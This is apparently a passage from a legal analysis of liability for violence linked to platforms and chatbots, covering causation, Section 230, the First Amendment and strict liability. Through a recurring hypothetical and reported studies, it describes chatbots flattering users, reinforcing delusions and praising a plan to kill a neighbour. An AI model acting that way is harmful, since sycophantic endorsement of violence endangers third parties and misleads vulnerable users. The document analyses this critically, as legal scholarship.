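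The law makes an exception when each of two causes would have been enough by itself. If two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, both are liable. This exception probably doesn't help the family. To treat the user's hatred and the chatbot's praise like the two fires, they would have to show that the praise would have been enough by itself, and praise is unlikely to make a man kill a neighbour he doesn't hate.

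Criminal courts apply the but-for test too. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that he would have lived without it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Burrage could not be given the longer sentence for a sale that results in death. A prosecutor who charged the chatbot company with reckless or negligent homicide would face the same difficulty. A complicity charge would avoid it, because complicity does not require but-for causation.

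### When another person's crime breaks the chain

A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of proximate cause, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. But it does not break the chain if it is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980), an unknown attacker shot a man in the lobby of a Manhattan office building while the attendant was away from his post. More than 100 crimes had been reported in the building in the previous 21 months. New York's highest court held that a jury could find the shooting foreseeable and the landlord liable.

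English criminal law gives more weight to the choice of the last person to act. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the defendant's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an adult who had made a free and informed decision. A corporate manslaughter charge against a British chatbot company would probably face the same objection, since the user chose to kill.

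### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, aged 18, drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, where he shot and killed ten Black people and wounded three other people. He had planned the attack for months and believed in the Great Replacement Theory, which holds that white populations are being deliberately replaced with immigrants and people of colour. In court in 2023, he said he had acted out of hatred and had believed what he read online, as Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*.

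Survivors and victims' relatives began suing social media companies in May 2023, according to Manatt's *Communications Decency Act Does Not Bar Claims Against Social Media Companies*. The defendants in the four suits included Meta, Google, Snap, Reddit, Discord, Amazon and 4chan. The plaintiffs alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed Gendron racist and violent posts to keep him engaged, and that he became addicted, isolated and radicalized. Some platforms, including 4chan, had no recommendation algorithm, so the plaintiffs relied on other allegedly addictive features, such as badges and streaks.

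The plaintiffs conceded that the First Amendment protects the racist posts, and that Section 230 bars claims against the companies merely for publishing them. They sued the companies as designers of defective products instead. The trial judge refused to dismiss the suits in March 2024, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2025 by three votes to two.

In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, Lindley (2025) wrote for the majority that the complaints were really about content, because the plaintiffs could not plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. In *Lemmon*, the danger came from a speed filter that Snap had made, but here it came from other people's posts, so Section 230 protected the companies. The plaintiffs also argued that choosing posts for Gendron made the recommendations the companies'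 own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Lindley disagreed, and added that if the recommendations were the companies' speech, the First Amendment would protect them, a result he called a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour.

He also thought that a claim based only on addiction would fail on causation, because addictive features could not by themselves have caused a mass murder and Gendron's crimes were an unforeseeable intervention that broke the chain of causation. Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* treats this passage as dicta, remarks that the decision did not depend on.

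Justice Nowak, dissenting, quoted Gendron's words, "I'm a literal addict to my phone". He pointed to features that keep people online whatever they are watching, such as videos that start automatically, feeds that never end and notifications sent through the night. The companies could have limited these without removing any posts. Nowak would have left proximate cause to a jury, since the court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

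The example of the cat videos shows that the racist posts were necessary to the crime, but the addictive features may have been necessary too. Without them, Gendron might have logged off before he had read enough to be persuaded. His statement that he believed what he read is good evidence of the posts' effect on him, but little evidence of what kept him reading.

### The ruling of New York's highest court

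The plaintiffs appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The court's *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed proximate and superseding cause among the questions for the September 2026 hearing. Everytown Law's *Brief for Plaintiffs Appellants* (2026) argued that addiction, regardless of content, was the proximate cause of the shooting. The state's attorney general supported the appeal, and the *Brief for Office of the New York State Attorney General* (2026) argued that the 2025 ruling had confused Section 230 with causation.

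On 23 November 2026 the plaintiffs lost by four votes to three. In an unsigned, six-paragraph opinion, the majority held that even if every allegation was true, Gendron's attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed and run their platforms. It called his crimes "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Because the majority decided this as a matter of law, no jury would consider the question.

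The court upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan on a different ground, Section 230. The plaintiffs had argued that Section 230 did not cover these companies because their services were addictive, but the court rejected this argument because they had never specified the addictive features. The dissenters agreed that the complaints against Twitch, Discord and 4chan were inadequate.

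In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) describes the vote as effectively 3–1–3, because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged wrongfully designed, addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. But the products had allegedly harmed Gendron, who then researched and planned extensively before he killed anyone. Halligan knew of no other case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. She also feared that liability would spread very widely if a correlation between social media use and harmful acts were enough to establish it.

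Judge Jenny Rivera wrote the dissent. According to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), she would have let juries decide whether mass shootings are so common that the companies should have known their products could trigger one. Peltz adds that the dissenters cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

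Foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted this attack on this supermarket, but it is much easier to foresee that some user of a feed full of racist propaganda will attack someone. Rivera's argument about notice is still weaker than the one in *Nallan*, where the earlier crimes happened in the landlord's own building. A history of attacks by people radicalized on the same platforms would be closer to *Nallan*. The 2025 appeals court discussed a possible example, a lawsuit against Facebook by the daughter of a man murdered by a white supremacist at a church in Charleston.

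The majority limited its ruling to the "unusual facts" of a case in which addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. Someone who sues over their own addiction can therefore still argue that the design caused it. The majority also did not decide whether Section 230 protects Meta, Google and Reddit from claims about addictive design. Halligan doubted that the court's existing test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", helps much in deciding how Section 230 applies to modern platforms.

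### Experiments and audits of feeds

Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers violent, so most experiments on feeds measure attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users. It found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

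Meta helped run both experiments. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the first experiment may have understated the ordinary feed's effects.

Two later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic measures warmed their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Showing them more of these posts cooled their feelings by about as much.

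*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 5,000 users over seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's political opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. This matters for the but-for test because an experiment that turns off an algorithm people have used for years may not detect the effects it has already had on them.

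An average can also hide a rare effect. If a feed made one user in 10,000 violent, an experiment on 20,000 people would find at most two such users, and no survey of average attitudes would detect the effect. On a platform with tens of millions of users, the same rate would still mean thousands of people made violent.

Some evidence does concern violent acts. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz compared German towns during the refugee crisis of the mid-2010s. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use, and internet and Facebook outages weakened that link. This is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, since an outage is unlikely to affect hatred in other ways. But the study concerns access to a platform, and does not show how much the ranking of posts contributed or which attackers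 would otherwise not have acted.

Audits examine what a recommendation system shows people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for about 800 users. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, so the algorithm's objective was a poor guide to what they wanted.

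The evidence against YouTube is weaker. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). A small group who already held resentful views about race or gender did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived from other websites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who did not subscribe.

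Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) came closer to the but-for test in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They trained programs on real users' viewing histories, then had some continue as the user had and others follow only the recommendations. The programs that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the others, especially when the user had watched a lot of it. A platform could cite this result to argue that a violent user had sought out the material himself.

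### Evidence on chatbots

Williams and colleagues simulated the susceptible users in their experiments, so the results are evidence of what a chatbot learns to write, but not of how people react to it.

The same limit applies to *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight language models on 16 scripted conversations with a user who becomes increasingly delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and they suggested help or another safety measure in only about a third of the replies where one was appropriate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed real conversations, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. When these users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases. Because the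 study included only people who reported harm and had no comparison group, it cannot show how often such conversations happen or whether the same people would have become delusional anyway.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, which is a reason to worry about making user approval an objective.

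Randomized experiments provide better evidence about how people respond. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the chatbot. This resembles the companion chatbot's effect on a man with a grievance, but the experiments measured what people said they intended to do about ordinary quarrels, not whether they became violent.

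Chatbots can also change beliefs for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues removed a chatbot's safeguards and told it to argue for conspiracy theories. It raised belief about as much as the opposing version lowered it. The choice between praise and discouragement, which the fix would change, can therefore matter a good deal. None of these studies measured violence.

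### From averages to one killing

Suppose that researchers did find out how often users attack people after each kind of reply. Let $r_1$ be the rate after an endorsement and $r_0$ the rate among similar users after a discouraging reply. If endorsements never prevent an attack, the share of attacks after an endorsement that would not otherwise have happened is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

The probability that an endorsement caused a particular act of violence exceeds one half only if endorsements more than double the rate of violence. Some American courts use that threshold for statistical evidence, as the Ninth Circuit did in 1995 in a suit over a morning-sickness drug.

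Because of the threshold, the answer on cause in fact can differ from the answer on whether a design is defective. In both rows of this invented example, one endorsement in 500 leads to an extra attack. Under the earlier cost calculation, that rate was enough to make the design defective.

| Users | Attacks after discouragement | Attacks after endorsement | Chance that the endorsement made the difference | Chance that the missing fix made the difference |
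|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 67% | 60% |
| Higher risk | 10 in 1,000 | 12 in 1,000 | 17% | 15% |

The final column allows for the one endorsement in ten that the fix would not have stopped. On these figures, the family would win if the user belonged to the lower-risk group and lose if he belonged to the higher-risk group, even though the company's design did the same amount of harm in both. The user already hated his neighbour, which suggests he belonged to the higher-risk group. Statistics alone would probably not prove the family's case, so the family would need evidence about the user himself.

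### What chat logs add

A feed's records show which posts a user saw and how long he watched them, but often not whether he watched with approval or disgust. In *Patterson*, Gendron's diary helped show which it was. A chatbot's log contains both sides of the conversation, with the time of each message, so a jury can see what the user was planning before the chatbot answered and what he wrote next.

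Suppose the user in the companion chatbot example wrote that he could never go through with his plan, the chatbot called him brave, and he wrote the next morning that he had bought a knife. A jury could reasonably conclude that the praise persuaded him to go ahead. If he had already bought the knife and chosen a date when he first mentioned the plan, the praise would seem much less important. An engineer could also run the logged messages through the second program to see whether the fix would have detected the threat, which would provide evidence about this conversation in place of the nine-in-ten average.

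Logs can also mislead. A man may boast to a chatbot or test its reactions, and the log will not record an argument he had with a neighbour that afternoon. His account after his arrest is also unreliable, because he may blame the software in the hope of a shorter sentence. In Chail's case, the messages supported his explanation for giving himself up, but he had his plan before he started talking to the chatbot, so it would have been hard to prove that the chatbot caused the attempt.

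On proximate cause, the neighbour's family has a stronger case than the Buffalo plaintiffs had. The tester had warned the manager in a report about users who named someone they wanted to hurt. An attack by one of those users is the danger that made it careless to release the chatbot without the fix, much as crime in the lobby was the danger in *Nallan*. The company would reply that the neighbour never used its product, that the user planned the murder for weeks, and that the tester had not reported any attacks. A judge who followed *Patterson* might accept this and dismiss the case. If the case continued, the family could still lose on cause in fact, because the log might show that the user had made up his mind before the chatbot first praised him.

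## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

The companion chatbot company could defeat the suit by the neighbour's family without disputing what caused the death, by arguing that Section 230 or the First Amendment bars it. Companies usually raise these defences in a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiffs have seen any internal documents. If either defence succeeds then, the company will not have to explain the tester's report to a jury.

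### What Section 230 requires

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that ignored what its users wrote seemed to run less risk. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, largely to remove the incentive not to moderate.

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three things a defendant must show to claim immunity under Section 230. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, as almost any website or app does. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information. Finally, the information must come from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A post can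 therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses the defence.

Courts usually decide whether a company is a provider of the content by asking if it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website made users state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect those questions from a housing discrimination claim, but did protect an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

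Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws but does not affect federal criminal law. Courts have applied it to state crimes as well as civil claims, so a company under state investigation, such as OpenAI in Florida, could try to raise it as a defence.

### Recommendation algorithms

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas by recommending its posts and connecting its supporters. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place material and whom to show it to, and that Facebook did not become the author by automating those decisions. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed, arguing that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it adds its own message that the user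 will like the suggestion.

The Fourth Circuit sided with the *Force* majority in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over the Charleston church murders. A victim's daughter alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the killer by showing him racist material because it held his attention. The court compared ranking posts to a newspaper editor's choice of stories for the front page. It also found that the complaint did not adequately connect the killer's use of Facebook to his crime.

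The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of a "blackout challenge" in which people choke themselves until they faint. She tried it and died. The Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression by the platform. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over other people's speech. The result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

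The weakness in *Anderson* is that a selection can be the publisher's expression while each item in it is still its author's. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgment even though readers wrote the letters. If every expressive choice by a publisher fell outside Section 230, the statute would protect very little publishing. Katzmann's argument is narrower and harder to answer, because no user wrote the message "you should join this group".

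The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a companion case to *Taamneh*, but sent the case back without answering it. In the Buffalo litigation, Lindley cited *Force* in ruling for the platforms in 2025, and New York's highest court then decided the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation. Two women who say Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case. Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

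A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's early appeal. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court did so because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Four months earlier, the Massachusetts high court had decided the opposite under its own state's rules. The difference matters because most of the damaging evidence in such cases comes from documents that companies hand over before trial.

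### Chatbots that write their own text

The companion chatbot company would easily meet the first part of the Section 230 test but would struggle with the third, which requires the information to come from someone else. No other person told the user that his plan was brave. Branum (2026) writes in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* that no court has decided whether a chatbot's output counts as information provided by another. The legislators who wrote the statute have said that it should not. At oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing among other people's content and would not be protected.

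Two California fraud cases that Judge Richard Seeborg decided on the same day in March 2026 suggest that Section 230 may treat amplifying content differently from generating it. Both concerned Facebook advertisements that criminals had used to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred their claims. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images, and he let the case proceed. He accepted that the tools would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompts, but considered it Meta's creation nonetheless. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), this means that Section 230 may have limited application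 to anything new that a model writes.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta had made the false statements, but that argument later lost them the case. In June, Seeborg held that if Meta had made them, the suit was a securities claim, which a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law.

The contrary view is that a model only recombines what others have supplied. Other people wrote its training text and the user wrote the prompt, so the information arguably comes from them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI, and draws on the Supreme Court's description of algorithms in *Taamneh* as passive and "agnostic". An older case, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), offers some support. A man sued because Google's automatic summary of a search result ran his name together with words about indecency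 with a child from a different case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, although no human had put those fragments side by side.

That argument works for a chatbot that quotes a web page, and perhaps for one that summarizes it faithfully. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contrasts such cases with a suit over a Google AI summary that allegedly made claims about a company that appeared nowhere on the internet. The companion chatbot's praise is like those claims. The user supplied the threat and the neighbour's name, and the chatbot learned English from text written by millions of other people, but none of them had called this plan brave. Under the material contribution test, the praise is what makes the conversation harmful, so a court that follows the test should reject the defence.

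A German court, which is not bound by Section 230, reached a similar result. According to Techdirt's *liability*, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google in 2026 to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI summaries, and treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a list of search results.

### Damages for violence inspired by words

If the chatbot's words are the company's own, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects them. It restricts damages as well as prosecutions, because when a court orders someone to pay for what they said, the state is penalizing speech. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won damages over a boycott by Black residents. One of the boycott's leaders, Charles Evers, had told a crowd that anyone who broke it would get his neck broken. The Supreme Court held that Evers was not liable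 for his speeches because no violence followed them soon enough to make them incitement.

Lower courts extended this approach to negligence claims over films, magazines and music. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a group of young people had sexually assaulted a nine-year-old girl with a bottle, days after NBC broadcast a film with a similar scene. A California appeals court ruled that her negligence claim against the network failed because she did not allege incitement. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old had died after trying a dangerous sexual practice that he read about in a magazine. A federal appeals court overturned a jury's award to his family because they had not proved incitement. The judges feared that liability for negligence would lead broadcasters and publishers to drop any material that an unstable person might imitate.

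*Weirum*, the radio contest case, is an exception to this pattern. The California Supreme Court rejected the station's free-speech defence in a few lines, saying that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because words caused it. Later California courts have limited *Weirum* to live broadcasts that urged listeners to do something dangerous. Because the companion chatbot replied live, the family has a reason to cite *Weirum* that the victim in *Olivia N.* did not have.

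### *Rice v. Paladin*

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him in order to inherit money from the boy's legal settlement. Perry had followed *Hit Man*, a book of step-by-step instructions for contract killing. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders.

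The Fourth Circuit allowed *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* to proceed in 1997. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime, not detailed instructions meant to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, and agreed to stop selling the book.

For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to attract and assist criminals, and that it knew some of them would use it to plan murders. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have inferred this intent from the book and its marketing even without the concession. But the court said the First Amendment might well prevent liability based only on knowing or foreseeing that someone could misuse information.

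The case therefore helps the neighbour's family less than its facts suggest, because the chatbot gave approval but no instructions, and the company would never concede that it meant to assist murderers. The victims of the Florida State University shooting would have a better argument about instructions if the gunman did get practical advice from ChatGPT, but they would still need evidence of what someone at OpenAI intended.

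*Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), a criminal case from Massachusetts, may be more useful to the family because it did not require proof of intent. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had spent days encouraging her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. When he became frightened and climbed out of a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide, she told him by phone to get back in. The state's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, which rested on wanton or reckless conduct. It rejected her free-speech defence, reasoning that the state was punishing her for a crime she had committed through words, not for expressing an opinion. But unlike Carter, who knew what was happening in the truck, nobody at the chatbot company knew about the user's plan.

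### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of these defendants were people or publishers who had chosen their words. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody communicates when a chatbot writes something. Its developers built it to produce almost any statement, including opinions they have never considered or would reject, so its replies express their views no more than a child's remarks express its parents'. The user is not the speaker either, because he wants something other than his own thoughts. The software has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it. Salib thinks the Constitution would still limit how governments regulate chatbots, because people have an interest in hearing even an unprotected speaker, such as a foreigner abroad. Courts would protect that interest, though less strictly than a speaker's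 own rights.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model has no communicative intent, so its output is not speech and users have at most a weak right to receive it. They find no binding American decision that protects anything created without significant, intentional human involvement, and cite a 1983 case in which a court declined to hear a claim about the free-speech rights of a talking cat. Their one exception is that some protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model toward a particular message.

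On the other side, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a chatbot's output will often count as its developer's speech, and that users have their own right to read it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) develops both points. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold infers that the reader's freedom matters rather than the source of the text. He also argues, based on *Moody*, that a developer exercises editorial control when it picks training data, sets objectives and adds guardrails.

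The strongest reason to protect chatbot output as speech is that a government could otherwise restrict the ideas it expresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports Branum's example of a law that lets chatbots recognize only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race. In its brief in *Garcia*, FIRE warned that if output is not speech, plaintiffs could win damages over the spread of ideas in ways that courts have always refused to allow against other media. Salib's weaker protection for listeners would probably stop Branum's imagined law, but it is less clear that the position of Atkinson and colleagues would.

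The editorial argument is weaker for a system tuned on engagement. In *Moody*, Justice Kagan said the Court was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave, without any independent standard for content. The companion chatbot was tuned to increase ratings and session length, so it looks much more like one of those feeds than like a newspaper. The company would have a better claim to editorial judgment if it had also trained the chatbot on written rules about what to say. But those rules would presumably forbid praising a murder plan, and the company would be seeking protection for a message its own rules prohibited.

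### Intent or ordinary fault

Whether the chatbot's praise counts as protected speech largely determines what a family suing the company has to prove. If the praise has the same protection as a political speech, the company can demand proof of incitement, which requires an intent that nobody at the company had. If the praise is not speech at all, the family can rely on ordinary negligence and product liability. The company's two defences also conflict, because Section 230 requires it to argue that the words came from somebody else, while its best First Amendment argument is that they are its own.

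| Theory of the chatbot's praise | Section 230 | First Amendment | What the family would probably have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the company's speech | No defence | Strong protection | Incitement, or intentional help as in *Rice* |
| It is information that others provided | Possible defence | Reached only if Section 230 fails | Nothing would be enough if Section 230 applies |
| It is nobody's speech, but users have a right to receive it | Probably no defence | Weaker protection | Ordinary fault, if liability does not restrict users too much |
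| It is nobody's speech, and users have no right to receive it | Probably no defence | None | Ordinary fault |

The company does not have to choose between free speech and platform immunity at the outset, since defendants may plead inconsistent defences. It can also avoid the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the output, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. But that right fits this case poorly, because a user's interest in being told that his plan to kill a man is brave is not much like Lamont's interest in reading a Chinese magazine.

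### Suing over design

Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by saying they are suing over a product's design, not over anything it published. The most important recent ruling in their favour came from the Massachusetts high court in April 2026, in a case where the state accused Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claims, in an opinion that Meta later filed with the U.S. Supreme Court in its *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026). The judges ruled that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if the claim concerns both the spread of information and its content. Infinite scrolling and autoplay concern only how information spreads, and the state said they prolonged use whatever the posts contained.

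Goldman objects in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, on his Technology & Marketing Law Blog, that choosing what to publish and choosing how to present it are a single decision. A newspaper makes an editorial choice both when it runs a story and when it puts it on page one in large type. He predicts that if courts separate the two, every plaintiff will rely on the distinction and Section 230 will no longer protect platforms. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* similarly calls infinite scrolling an editorial decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief in the Buffalo case took a middle position. It would protect recommendation algorithms unless they materially contribute to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech, and it would leave companies liable for harmful design decisions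 that can be separated from publishing.

One way to test a design claim is to change the content and see whether the injury remains. A child who loses sleep because an app never stops playing videos would lose it whether the videos showed cats or football, so that claim passes. The claim in *Lemmon* also passes, because the speed filter would have encouraged fast driving whatever caption the driver added. Lindley applied the same test to the Buffalo suits in the remark about cooking tutorials, and they failed because the injury depended on the content.

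The companion chatbot also fails this test, because the harm depended on what it said. If it had spent those weeks praising the user's gardening, it would not have encouraged a murder. The proposed fix depends on content too, since the second program looks for threats and replaces approval with discouragement. The family could instead point to features unrelated to any message, such as reminders that draw users back. But it would then face the problem that defeated the Buffalo plaintiffs, which is that it becomes harder to show a defect caused the killing the further that defect is from the words.

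This failure matters little for Section 230, because the company wrote the words, but it matters a great deal for the First Amendment. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that the design claims in *Garcia* were really about content, because the harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling government interest and the least restrictive means. Branum replies in effect that a defective design does not gain immunity merely because the product communicates. Both can be right about different defects, but a court should treat the claim that a chatbot praised a murder plan as a complaint about words.

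Admitting this doesn't mean the family must lose. Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected protesters from damages for picketing a soldier's funeral with hateful signs. The Court stressed that the signs addressed public issues, and said that speech on purely private matters receives less protection. A plan to kill a neighbour is a private matter, so speech about it should receive less protection.

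The First Amendment does not always require proof of intent. The Supreme Court requires only recklessness for threats, and since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) it has let states compensate private individuals for defamation if they prove negligence. A court could apply the recklessness standard to private encouragement to kill a particular person. The family would then need to show that the manager consciously disregarded a substantial risk of violence. This would be difficult without data on attacks, but far easier than proving that the manager wanted the neighbour to die.

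Requiring at least some fault would also answer Barthold's best precedent, *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know its contents. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because a bookseller facing that liability would stock only books he had read, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. The chatbot company's manager had read the tester's report and knew of a fix that would leave most conversations alone. Holding the company liable for ignoring that fix would not put it in Smith's position, though strict liability for every harmful reply might do so.

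## Proposals for strict liability

In the companion chatbot example, the neighbour's family has unusually good evidence of carelessness, because a tester reported the danger and the manager released the chatbot anyway. A family without such a report might lose. Under strict liability, neither family would have to prove what anyone at the company knew or should have done, though both would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Product liability is strict in name, but proving a design defect often takes much the same evidence as proving negligence. Some scholars would therefore make AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, as the law does with people who blast with dynamite. Others would make companies liable for what their AI systems do, as they are for what their employees do at work, or make companies or an industry fund pay for every physical injury AI causes.

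### Abnormally dangerous activities

A contractor who blasts rock must pay for the damage even if he took every precaution. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke into disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand, and argues that frontier AI, the most advanced systems, should be treated similarly.

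American judges often decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing the six factors in section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*.

| Factor | The companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| How high the risk of harm is | Unknown, because nobody has counted the attacks |
| How serious the harm is likely to be | Very serious, since someone may die |
| Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk | The fix prevents nine endorsements in ten, but not all of them |
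| How uncommon the activity is | 40 million people use this chatbot alone |
| How unsuitable the location is | Means little for software |
| Whether the danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed, since many users want company and advice |

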